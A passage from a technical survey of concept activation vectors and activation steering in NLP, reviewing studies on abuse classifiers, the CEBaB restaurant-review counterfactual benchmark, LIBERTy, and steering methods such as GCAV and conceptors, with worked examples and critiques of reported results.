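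*KTCR* (Garg, Kavuri and colleagues, 2024) built on the method. It used Degree of Explicitness to select implicit tweets, trained a large "teacher" model on them, and gave a smaller "student" model an extra training term based on a CAV for implicit hate. The best AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the earlier method, but that version used 5,000 tweets for the teacher in addition to the student's 3,000. With 3,000 for each, the AUC was 0.84 and the F1 score was the same as before, at 0.61. The best version also did worse on Wikipedia comments, with an F1 score of 0.76.

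It is hard to say how much of this comes from the CAV. The formula for the training term penalises gradients that line up with the vector, but the text describes the term as rewarding them.

### Negative emotion as proof of abuse

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether a classifier treats negative emotion as sufficient for abuse, which would mean calling every text that contains it abusive. A classifier may reasonably treat negative emotion as a sign of abuse, but not as sufficient. People who describe discrimination against themselves often use words that express negative emotion, so this mistake would be especially likely to harm them.

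The team compared three RoBERTa classifiers. One was the classifier from the sentiment study, called Civil here after its training data, and the others were Jigsaw and TweetEval. As a reference, they took 140 hateful test sentences, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting", and 140 that object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." They measured accuracy at every possible decision threshold and subtracted the average from 1. With equal numbers of the two kinds, this comes to:

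false sufficiency = 0.5 − (average probability for hateful − average probability for harmless) / 2

The result was 0.40 for the Jigsaw classifier, 0.41 for Civil and 0.50 for TweetEval. The TweetEval classifier therefore assigned about the same average probability of abuse to hateful sentences as to objections to them. Jigsaw had the largest gap between the two averages, at only 0.20.

The team then tried to reach the same ranking without labelled test sentences. Alongside the usual TCAV score, they introduced one for magnitude:

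magnitude = sum of the positive sensitivities / number of texts

For the four film reviews used earlier to explain sensitivity, this would be 1.62/4, or about 0.41. The concept examples combined the names of protected groups with words for anger and disgust. Jigsaw and TweetEval both had a TCAV score of 1, but Jigsaw's magnitude was 0.04 and TweetEval's was 0.15, so only the magnitude distinguished the worst classifier.

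It was less successful with the other two. In a second experiment, with "They are ___" and separate concepts for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, Jigsaw did best on the labelled sentences for all four emotions, but Civil had the lowest magnitude for all four. This may be because magnitude depends on the scale of a classifier's raw scores. Doubling every raw score would double the magnitude without changing which texts the classifier rates as more likely abusive than not. The team says the metrics are only good for comparing classifiers, but differences in scale affect those comparisons.

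The second experiment's results also conflict with those of the sentiment study. Civil had scored 0.87 for toxicity with very negative adjectives in "They are ___". Here it scored 0.48 for disgust and 0.26 for anger, neither significantly different from random. The word lists were different, and so were the vectors, because the team had returned to linear probes trained against random tweets. The new scores don't show that Civil is insensitive to negative words, since adding very negative sentences had clearly raised its toxicity probability.

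### Looking for identity in other language models

All these studies worked with classifiers already trained to detect abuse. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer instead tested whether concept vectors could find gender, race, religion and disability in the activations of general language models. Finding these attributes matters for fairness checks because few data sets label the groups that a text mentions.

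Researchers trained a probe for each group and tested it on new texts from the same data set and from others. For gender in short biographies, the F1 score was 0.91 with a probe trained on biographies and 0.45 with one trained on other data. For online comments, where labels for most groups are rare, the average F1 score was 0.38 with probes trained on comments and 0.23 with probes trained on other data. Probes trained on texts that mention race were almost useless for recognising African American English in tweets, with an F1 score of 0.08, although both tasks are called "race".

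Vectors made from short lists of group names, with no training texts, sometimes did about as well as the probes and gave better results for marginalised groups than for majorities. Schröder and colleagues found none of the methods convincing without further work. They suggest nonlinear methods may suit identity concepts better.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) starts from a toxicity classifier with learned concept dimensions and trains a weight for each dimension, without naming the identity concepts. The training aims to reduce false alarms triggered by mentions of identity, and changes in the prediction when one group's name replaces another's, while otherwise keeping the original predictions as far as possible.

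## Checking the scores against restaurant reviews edited by people

Conceptual sensitivity measures how quickly a classifier's output changes when its activations move very slightly in the direction of a concept. Someone asking how much a rating depends on the food usually wants to know what the classifier would have predicted if the food had been bad and everything else the same. The two answers can differ because the rate of change over a tiny step may not hold over a large one, and moving in that direction may lead to activations that no real text produces.

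Nejadgholi and colleagues checked their scores partly by adding sentences to tweets, but this also made the tweets longer. A cleaner check needs pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such pairs for *CEBaB*.

### One review and its edit

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the website OpenTable. Workers rewrote the reviews to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and tried to keep everything else the same. An aspect can be positive, negative or, if the review doesn't reveal it, unknown. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

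One original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Its ratings were 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the majority rating is two stars. A worker asked to make the food positive changed "average" to "above average". The new ratings were 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, so adding one word raised the majority rating by one star. The labels are a little imprecise, though, since three of the five people read "average" food as negative, one read it as positive and one couldn't tell.

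In 99% of the aspect edits, the majority label matched the worker's goal. Keeping everything else the same was harder. For example, the data set includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as a review with negative ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as a version with unknown ambiance. The rating rises from one star to five, but the change in ambiance can hardly explain this. Different workers also edited the same review differently when given the same goal. Among 176 pairs of such edits, most had majority ratings within one star of each other.

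### The causal concept effect

To measure what an edit does to a classifier, one runs both versions through it and subtracts:

individual causal concept effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

The output is five probabilities, one per star rating. Strictly speaking, the effect concerns the review that the same diner would have written after a different meal. Nobody can observe that review, so the worker's edit takes its place. The average effect over all pairs with the same change is the causal concept effect, an idea from a 2019 paper that Kim co-wrote.

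Abraham and colleagues computed this average for a BERT model they had trained on the reviews, using the most probable star rating as its output. They also computed the average change in the human ratings. For a change from negative to positive, the results in stars were:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
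| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects have the same order of importance for BERT as for the human raters, and BERT's figures for food and noise are close to theirs. BERT's predictions depend more on service and ambiance than the human ratings do. Some of this gap may come from the choice of texts, since the human averages include the training set.

### Three ways to be wrong

An explanation method has to predict the individual effect from the original review, without seeing the edit. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual effect, and the benchmark uses three distances:

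- L2 distance: the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. It depends on both direction and size.
- Cosine distance: 1 minus the cosine similarity. It depends only on direction, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one.
- Norm difference: the difference between the lengths of the two lists. It depends only on size.

Suppose a classifier gives the original review the probabilities (0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0) and the edited one (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0). The effect is (−0.1, −0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0), which has a length of 0.58. Three bad predictions would get these errors:

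| Predicted effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Opposite direction, right size | 1.17 | 2 | 0 |
| Almost zero, in an unrelated direction | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |

The second prediction is as misleading as possible and still gets a perfect norm difference, so one needs to read the three distances together.

### How TCAV did

The standard TCAV score is a share of texts, so it can't predict the effect of an edit on one review. Abraham and colleagues therefore used the raw sensitivity for each star rating k, with v as the concept vector:

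predicted effect for k = tanh(gradient of the raw score for k · v)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as a difference between two probabilities. To find v, they trained a linear support vector machine to separate reviews that reveal the aspect from reviews that don't.

They compared this with several other methods. Their baseline, Approx, looks for a different diner's review with the aspect labels that the edited review should have. To predict the effect of better food in the example above, it would take the classifier's output for another review with good food and bad service, and subtract the output for the original. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels, then measures how the prediction changes when one label changes. CONEXP subtracts the average output for all reviews with the old label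 from the average for those with the new one.

The other three work inside the model. INLP removes the directions that reveal an aspect from the activations, CausaLM retrains the language model to lose the aspect, and ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among several concept vectors. The random row is the difference between two random lists of probabilities. These are the errors for two of the four classifiers, where lower is better:

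| Method | BERT: L2 | BERT: cosine | BERT: norm | GPT-2: L2 | GPT-2: cosine | GPT-2: norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
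| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

TCAV predicted the direction of an effect no better than chance. The same was true for RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network, with cosine distances of 1.01 and 1.02. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the simple baseline did best overall, which is fair for the size of the effects, but S-Learner had the lowest L2 distance for all four classifiers.

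TCAV's errors look like the last row of the worked example, with a cosine distance of 1 and almost equal values for the other two measures. This suggests that its predicted effects were close to zero. If so, the average true effect for BERT had a length of about 0.8, and always predicting no change would also have given an L2 distance of about 0.8. The winning baseline has a real advantage on direction, but its L2 distance was 0.81, so on that measure it seems to have done no better than predicting no change.

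This would also explain why TCAV did fairly well when the classifier had only two classes, favourable and unfavourable, a result that Abraham and colleagues left unexplained. Its L2 distance for BERT was 0.31, level with S-Learner's. Most edits don't turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, so the true effects are small, and a method that predicts effects near zero will be close to them.

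### Was it a fair test?

The test put TCAV at a disadvantage in several ways. Approx and S-Learner use the direction of the change and a classifier's estimates of the review's other aspects. The TCAV formula uses neither, so its result for "food" is the same whether the edit makes the food better or worse. If a pair of reviews is counted in both directions and the formula gives the same list for both, the average cosine distance is 1 for any concept vector, because the true effects are exact opposites and a distance of 0.7 in one direction means 1.3 in the other.

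INLP doesn't use the direction either, yet it had the lowest cosine distance for BERT, so the missing direction is only part of the explanation. INLP can get the direction from the review itself, since removing information about the food should lower the rating if the food was good and raise it if the food was bad. A gradient doesn't reverse in this way just because the review is negative.

The choice of vector made things worse. The vector separates reviews that reveal something about the food from those that don't, so praise and complaints are on the same side. But the largest effects in the benchmark come from changing bad food into good food, and the food comes up in both versions. A vector from complaints to praise would have been the natural choice for those edits. Abraham and colleagues could then have multiplied its sensitivity by the distance that such an edit usually moves the activations,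 with a plus or minus sign for the direction, but they didn't try this.

Tanh doesn't correct for scale. It leaves a sensitivity of 0.03 per unit at about 0.03, even if the edit moves the activations by ten units. It also doesn't turn raw scores into probabilities. Raising all five raw scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the formula would return five positive numbers.

TCAV was meant to describe a whole class, but the benchmark scored predictions for single reviews. Abraham and colleagues chose this because they think explaining actual predictions is the most practical question. The result is good evidence against reading a raw sensitivity as the effect of changing a text, but it is much weaker evidence about the ordinary TCAV score, which they didn't test.

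### Learning from edited texts

None of these methods trained on edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does, and it cut the errors sharply. The method trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the classifier on ordinary reviews and to predict its output after a review is edited. In one version, the copy reads the original review plus a special token that means, for instance, "change food to negative", and learns to match the classifier's output for the edited review.

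A second version is closer to the idea of a concept vector. Wu and colleagues reserve a block of activations for each aspect, 192 numbers wide in BERT. To simulate bad food, they replace the food block with the one from another review in which the food is bad. Training then adjusts the copy until this replacement gives the right output. TCAV looks for a concept in a finished network, but here the training puts the concept in a known place. The explanation is therefore about the copy, which may work differently inside from the classifier it imitates. (The copies were about as accurate as the originals, and Wu and colleagues suggest using them as replacements.)

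Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, took a more direct route and had a language model edit the review. They told ChatGPT which aspect to change and which to leave alone, ran the result through the classifier and subtracted. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on CEBaB's human edits. For BERT classifiers, the errors were:

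| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Trained copy, using other reviews with matching labels | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Trained copy, using human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT edit, with three examples in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Edit by T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The copies in the table are of the first version, which uses the special token. The last two rows come from a different study with its own BERT classifier, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.

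Gat and colleagues got similar results for two Llama 2 chat models, which rated the reviews without any training on them. Averaging over ten edits reduced the errors further. They found that looking up a matching review can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, but their best lookup method had an average error of 0.52 across all models and distances, compared with 0.30 for ChatGPT's edits.

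They also prove, more generally, that for any explanation computed only from observed data, one can construct a case with a hidden common cause in which the explanation ranks two concepts by importance in the wrong order. This is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how often such mistakes happen in a sentiment classifier.

These results make editing text the obvious way to measure a concept's effect if you can run the classifier on new text. Editing requires neither access to activations nor a concept vector. Researchers have applied the same idea to other questions. For example, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the causal effects of concepts on a language model's answers with the effects implied by the model's explanations of those answers.

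### When the editor changes too much

A language model asked to make a review negative may also shorten it or tidy up the grammar. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), corrects for these side effects with a second rewrite. Suppose making a positive text negative lowers its score by 1, while the tidying in each rewrite raises it by 0.3. Comparing the original with the negative version gives an effect of −0.7. Rewriting the negative version back to positive produces a text that has also been tidied, so the difference between the two rewrites is −1. The correction works only if the side effects of the two rewrites are about the same.

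*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) raises a different objection, that most tests change only one concept at a time and so can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts combine. In CEBaB, for example, bad service might matter less when the food is excellent, and a test would need to change both to detect this. The paper also warns that unconstrained edits by language models can drift away from natural text.

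CEBaB is still in use. *MCCE* (2024) tests a newer explanation method against its baselines, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses its aspect labels as ordinary data, not to score explanations. But CEBaB's reviews are short and cover only restaurants, and its four aspects are related in simple ways.

### Texts generated from a causal graph

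In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced human edits with texts whose origin they controlled completely. They wrote a causal graph, which lists concepts and rules for how each one influences others, and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into text. In the three data sets, classifiers predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses about their work, a disease from medical forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

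To make a counterfactual text, they change one concept, update the concepts it influences in their graph, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same personal details and outline. In one example, they change a nurse from male to female. Because gender influences department in their graph, the nurse also moves from psychiatry to intensive care, whereas CEBaB's workers would have left the department unchanged.

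Under these rules, edits by a language model no longer scored best. The error below is the average of the three distances. The second column is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes has the larger effect on a class probability.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Lookup by predicted concept labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
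| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit the way people do, and that agreement with human edits doesn't measure causal effects. The second claim seems too strong, because CEBaB's reference is still the classifier's actual response to an actual text in which the food got worse. The two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB holds the other concepts fixed, while the other benchmark lets them change according to a causal graph. Gemini wasn't given the full graph, so it had no information about how often a change of gender should move a nurse to another department. For a restaurant review, where the question is what the food alone contributes, CEBaB's version seems more useful.

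The prompt may also have raised Gemini's error slightly. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt they used as the best of four, but in their comparison a prompt that listed all the concepts had a lower error, 0.54 against 0.57. The difference is far too small to close the gap.

LIBERTy also tests whether a method can rank concepts by their overall importance to a model, which is closer to what TCAV was designed to do. Such a ranking doesn't require the direction of a change or a prediction for a single text. Toker and colleagues computed TCAV vectors and passed them to ConceptSHAP, which scores each concept by its average contribution when added to every possible group of the others. Across three data sets and three models, the share of concept pairs in the right order ranged from 0.19 to 0.62 and averaged 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from a random order. The best lookup method averaged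 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the data set.

The scores were lowest for the medical posts, where a symptom is either present or absent. This suggests that the low scores aren't just due to concepts like age and race, for which a vector that separates texts with a concept from texts without it makes little sense. ConceptSHAP could also be a cause, since it had larger L2 errors than TCAV on CEBaB when it used the same kind of vectors. Neither benchmark has tested the ordinary TCAV score, which is the one Captum and LIT report.

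## Changing sentiment by moving activations along a concept vector

Conceptual sensitivity measures how the model's output responds to an infinitely small step along a concept vector. Steering moves the activations a finite distance along the vector, then runs the rest of the network on the changed activations.

"Steering" can mean changing a classifier's activations so that it labels the same review differently, or changing a language model's activations while it writes so that its text becomes more favourable. The classifier's own output shows whether steering worked, but something else has to judge the language model's text, usually a separate sentiment classifier.

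### The smallest push that satisfies a probe

A short push may do nothing, and a long one can turn the output into gibberish. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate a separate push for each text. Their method, GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vectors), starts from a logistic-regression probe with weights w and bias b. The concept vector v is w divided by its length, ‖w‖. A push of size ε replaces the activations a with a + εv, which raises the probe's score, w · a + b, by ε‖w‖. Since the probe's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the score has to reach ln(p / (1 − p)) for the probability to reach a target p. The required push is therefore:

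ε = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − b − w · a] / ‖w‖

If the probability is already high enough, the method makes no change. To remove a concept, one sets a low target probability, which makes ε negative.

Suppose the probe for "positive" has weights (3, 4) and bias 0, and a text has the activations (−1, 0). Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The text's score is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. Raising the probability to 0.9 requires a score of ln 9, or about 2.20, so the activations must move (2.20 + 3)/5, or about 1.04, along v, to (−0.376, 0.832). No shorter move would reach that probability, because the probe's score rises fastest in the direction of its weights.

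Suppose a sentiment classifier applies the weights (4, −3) to the same layer. Its score is 4 × (−1) − 3 × 0 = −4 before the push and 4 × (−0.376) − 3 × 0.832 = −4 afterwards. The push raises the probe's output from 5% to 90% but doesn't change the classifier's score, because the push direction (0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to the classifier's weights (4, −3).

A push of 0.8 along (0.8, −0.6) would bring the classifier to its decision boundary without changing the probe's output. The target probability is therefore a way to choose the size of the push. Whether the push changes the prediction depends on the angle between the concept vector and the direction the later layers use.

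### GCAV on film reviews

To get a vector for a language model, Zhang and colleagues write about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts per concept and train probes on the resulting activations. One version, GCAV-Input, labels each activation by whether its prompt was written to elicit the concept. Another, GCAV-Output, uses only the prompts whose responses showed or lacked the concept as intended.

The sentiment test used 1,000 negative IMDB reviews, each cut after 32 tokens. Llama-2-7b and its chat version had to continue them with positive text, and SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, classified the results. The three comparison methods were a written instruction; Arithmetic, which combines next-word probabilities; and ActAdd, which adds, at a fixed strength, a vector made from pairs of prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, so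 a low value suggests fluent text.

| Method | Chat model: success | Chat model: perplexity | Base model: success | Base model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently does better than the others. This is true of GCAV-Output on the chat model, but on the base model Arithmetic has the highest success rate. Arithmetic's text there has a perplexity of 45, so it is probably not much use.

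The lead over a plain instruction is also small. On the chat model it is about 29 reviews in 1,000, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five if the two sets of continuations are treated as independent. The comparison also does not include the unsteered models, so it is unclear how many continuations would have turned positive anyway.

The evidence for GCAV is stronger for toxicity. On 1,000 very toxic prompts, the instruction slightly raised the chat model's average toxicity, from 0.18 to 0.19, while GCAV-Output lowered it to 0.09.

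They chose the layers by experiment, steering six groups of neighbouring layers in turn. Success in the sentiment task peaked after layer 10 and then declined. From about the fifth layer, it roughly followed the accuracy of each layer's probe on new data, which is useful because testing a probe takes much less work than generating and judging text. However, this pattern comes from one concept in one model, and the example with (4, −3) shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee effective steering.

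GCAV's main advantage is supposed to be that it calculates the size of the push separately for each input. In the toxicity experiment, that size correlated only weakly with the prompt's measured toxicity (0.23 for GCAV-Input and 0.15 for GCAV-Output). ActAdd, the only competing method with a fixed push, also uses a different vector, so comparing it with GCAV doesn't separate the effect of adjusting the push from the effect of the vector.

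The formula does help when steering several concepts together. A push towards "sports" can also change the output of the "positive" probe, so Zhang and colleagues look for the set of pushes with the smallest total size that brings every probe's output to its target. They steered the chat model towards positive, formal text about sport and gradually raised the target for sport. The text became more about sport, while the scores for formality and sentiment stayed stable or improved slightly. With ActAdd, the topic hardly changed and the other two scores fluctuated.

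They attribute the slight improvement in sentiment to the text drifting from film reviews to discussions of sport, which are less negative. A continuation can apparently score better because it is no longer a review of the film, and a classifier that only measures positivity can't detect that change of topic.

### Averaging and cleaning the vector

A probe's weights depend on which examples it was trained on. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore train 1,000 probes per concept, each on 2,000 texts drawn from a pool of 10,000. They use the mean and standard deviation of each weight to define a distribution of possible concept vectors, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. They can then sample new vectors from this distribution, close to the mean or further away.

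To test this on emotion, they had GPT-4o write joyful and angry film reviews and computed vectors for "joyful". Then they asked Llama-2-7B chat for angry reviews while adding the vector at nearly every layer. One review changed from "Awful, predictable, and cringeworthy" to "Creative writing, beautiful acting, fun movie". GPT-4o rated the results for joy and for incoherence. These are the ratings at the strength that gave each method its most joyful text:

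| Vector | Joyfulness | Incoherence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.80 | 5.44 |
| One probe trained on all the examples | 3.02 | 5.92 |
| Cloud, within 1 standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 |
| Cloud, within 5 standard deviations | 2.46 | 4.77 |

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that vectors from near the centre of the cloud are more robust than a single probe, but their full results look more like a trade-off. Across the nine steering strengths they tried, the single probe's vector produced more joyful text at six, and the cloud vector produced more coherent text at six.

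The difference between the last two rows, 2.98 and 2.46, is also odd. They steered with the average of the sampled vectors, and if the samples lie evenly around the mean, their average should be close to the mean whether the range is one standard deviation or five. The difference may therefore be mostly noise, which would be a reason to be cautious about the other differences too.

A later method tries to clean the examples' activations before computing the vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They score each dictionary direction by how well its strength separates the two sets of examples:

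score = |average in positive examples − average in negative examples| / (sum of the two variances)

They multiply the strengths of the best directions by a factor m, between 10 and 100 for Llama-3.1-8B, rebuild the activations and compute the concept vector as usual. For the difference in means, the algebra gives:

new vector = old vector + (m − 1) × (the part of the old vector that comes from the selected directions)

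Suppose the old vector contains 0.5 of a direction for praise and 0.5 of a direction for text length. If the method selects praise and m is 10, the new vector contains 5 of praise and still 0.5 of length, so the noise from length matters much less. But the method would also amplify a confound like Captum's full stops, because the full stops separate the two sets so well.

Here the success rate is the increase in the share of 50 test prompts that get the desired output, so it can be negative. For the two concepts closest to sentiment, the results on Llama-3.1-8B were:

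| Concept | Probe | Cleaned probe | Difference in means | Cleaned difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

The reported gains across six concepts are 4 to 16 percentage points, although one was only 2. With 50 prompts, a 4-point gain is a difference of two prompts. The cleaned versions also had many more settings to tune (seven choices for the number of directions times five for m), so if the table reports the best setting for each concept, some of the smaller gains could come from trying more settings.

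In the uncleaned columns, the difference in means beat the probe for four of the six concepts and was twice as successful for Amazon reviews, but it was clearly the worst vector for joyful film reviews. No construction seems to be best for steering in general.

### Where the vector is read off

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that a concept can look impossible to steer only because the vector was taken from the wrong token. They used 512 concepts in five classes: moods, fears, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. The concept examples are ordinary prompts preceded by an instruction, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage," and the contrast examples are prompts without the instruction.

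Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's answer: a marker that opens a heading, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the heading, and a line break. Researchers usually pick one of them and use it at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice had these effects on the share of concepts steered successfully:

| Token | Fears | Moods | Average of the five classes |
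|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction. They reason that the instruction can affect a token's activations only through attention.

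Attention also replaces the usual yes-or-no labels. An instruction to be afraid of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", so it makes little sense to label both prompts 1. Each prompt's label is instead the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, which the training algorithm learns to predict. The complete method steered about 95% of the 512 concepts, while earlier methods steered less than half.

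The improvement matters less for sentiment, because the token used in the earlier work, the closing marker, already gave 99% for moods, the class closest to sentiment. The gains came from fears, experts and other concepts where that token worked badly. The vectors also represent the effect of an instruction to play a role, which differs somewhat from a concept defined by favourable and unfavourable reviews.

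They also tested which layers to steer, using a permutation test to find those where attention to the instruction was unusually high. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these were mostly layers 5 to 20, but steering every layer worked best. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, steering about 70 of the layers worked best, and steering half of them worked nearly as well.

### Multiplying instead of adding

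Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, object to using one direction at all, since sentiment shows up in vocabulary, syntax and the structure of an argument. They pool the activations of positive and negative sentences, find the main directions in which these lie, and build a matrix called a conceptor. It multiplies the activations along each direction by:

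γ = σ / (σ + 1/α²)

Here σ is the average squared activation along the direction, and α is an adjustable parameter. With α = 10, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its strength and one with σ = 0.01 keeps half. Steering either replaces the original activations with the result or mixes the two.

A conceptor can't do everything that adding a vector can, although they argue that it can because the main directions in the Gemma models contain at least 95% of the positive-minus-negative vector. Suppose a text has the activations (−1, 2), where the first number measures favourability, and the conceptor multiplies them by 0.99 and 0.5. The result is (−0.99, 1). The first number is still negative, because shrinking a number never changes its sign, while adding (2, 0) would have made it positive. The conceptor can only make the sentiment that is already there a larger part of the whole.

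On 500 new prompts, conceptors still did well. The win ratio is the share of prompts where the steered text scores higher than the unsteered text on the target dimension:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Adding the average of all the examples | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Adding the "DiffMean" vector | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The "DiffMean" vector here is unusual, however, because it subtracts the average of random sentences from the average of positive and negative sentences together, so most of the difference between praise and complaint cancels out. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose it because they wanted to steer towards sentiment in general, whether positive or negative. The comparison therefore doesn't show that conceptors are better than an ordinary positive-minus-negative vector at making text more positive.

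Fluency is a better argument for conceptors. A setting counted as degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the normal length, usually because the model was repeating itself. Mixing the conceptor's result with the original activations was degenerate in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for the DiffMean vector and 58% for the plain average. Fully replacing the activations with the conceptor's result steered more strongly but was degenerate in 38%.

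Small tests can also overstate how well a setting works. In the smaller model, the best sentiment setting had a win ratio of 0.82 on the 50 prompts used for the search, but only 0.68 on 500 new prompts. The median setting had a win ratio of about 0.5, the value expected if steering had no effect.

### Texts that move the wrong way

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now over a larger one later. None of the behaviours was sentiment. Each test question had two possible answers. Steering raised the average preference for the intended answer but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

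Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a steering vector would work. One is how closely the examples agree on a direction. Each question has two answers, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. If the differences for four questions are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the average is (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as the first two and is at right angles to the others. Behaviours were easier to steer when their differences had a high average cosine similarity to the vector.

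The other property is how far apart the two groups lie along the vector, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = |difference between the group averages| / √(average of the two variances)

Both can be calculated before generating any text, so they can provide a warning using little compute. The evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviours in one fairly old model, so it would be worth checking that the correlation also holds for sentiment before relying on it.

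Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better than the others on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard with the rest. Better prompts don't seem to be enough if the model has no single direction for the behaviour.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts steering as a failure when the intended token isn't the most probable next token, and sorts failures by cause. In 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the model family, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering vector, which the paper treats as missing knowledge in the model. In another 10 to 35%, the intended token ranked second to fifth, so steering helped but not enough. A further 10 to 27% occurred where small changes to the activations had large and erratic effects.

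For sentiment, activations that point away from a concept vector wouldn't indicate missing knowledge. A negative review's activations should point away from a vector for "positive", and this is usually why people steer them.

### Why success doesn't identify the direction

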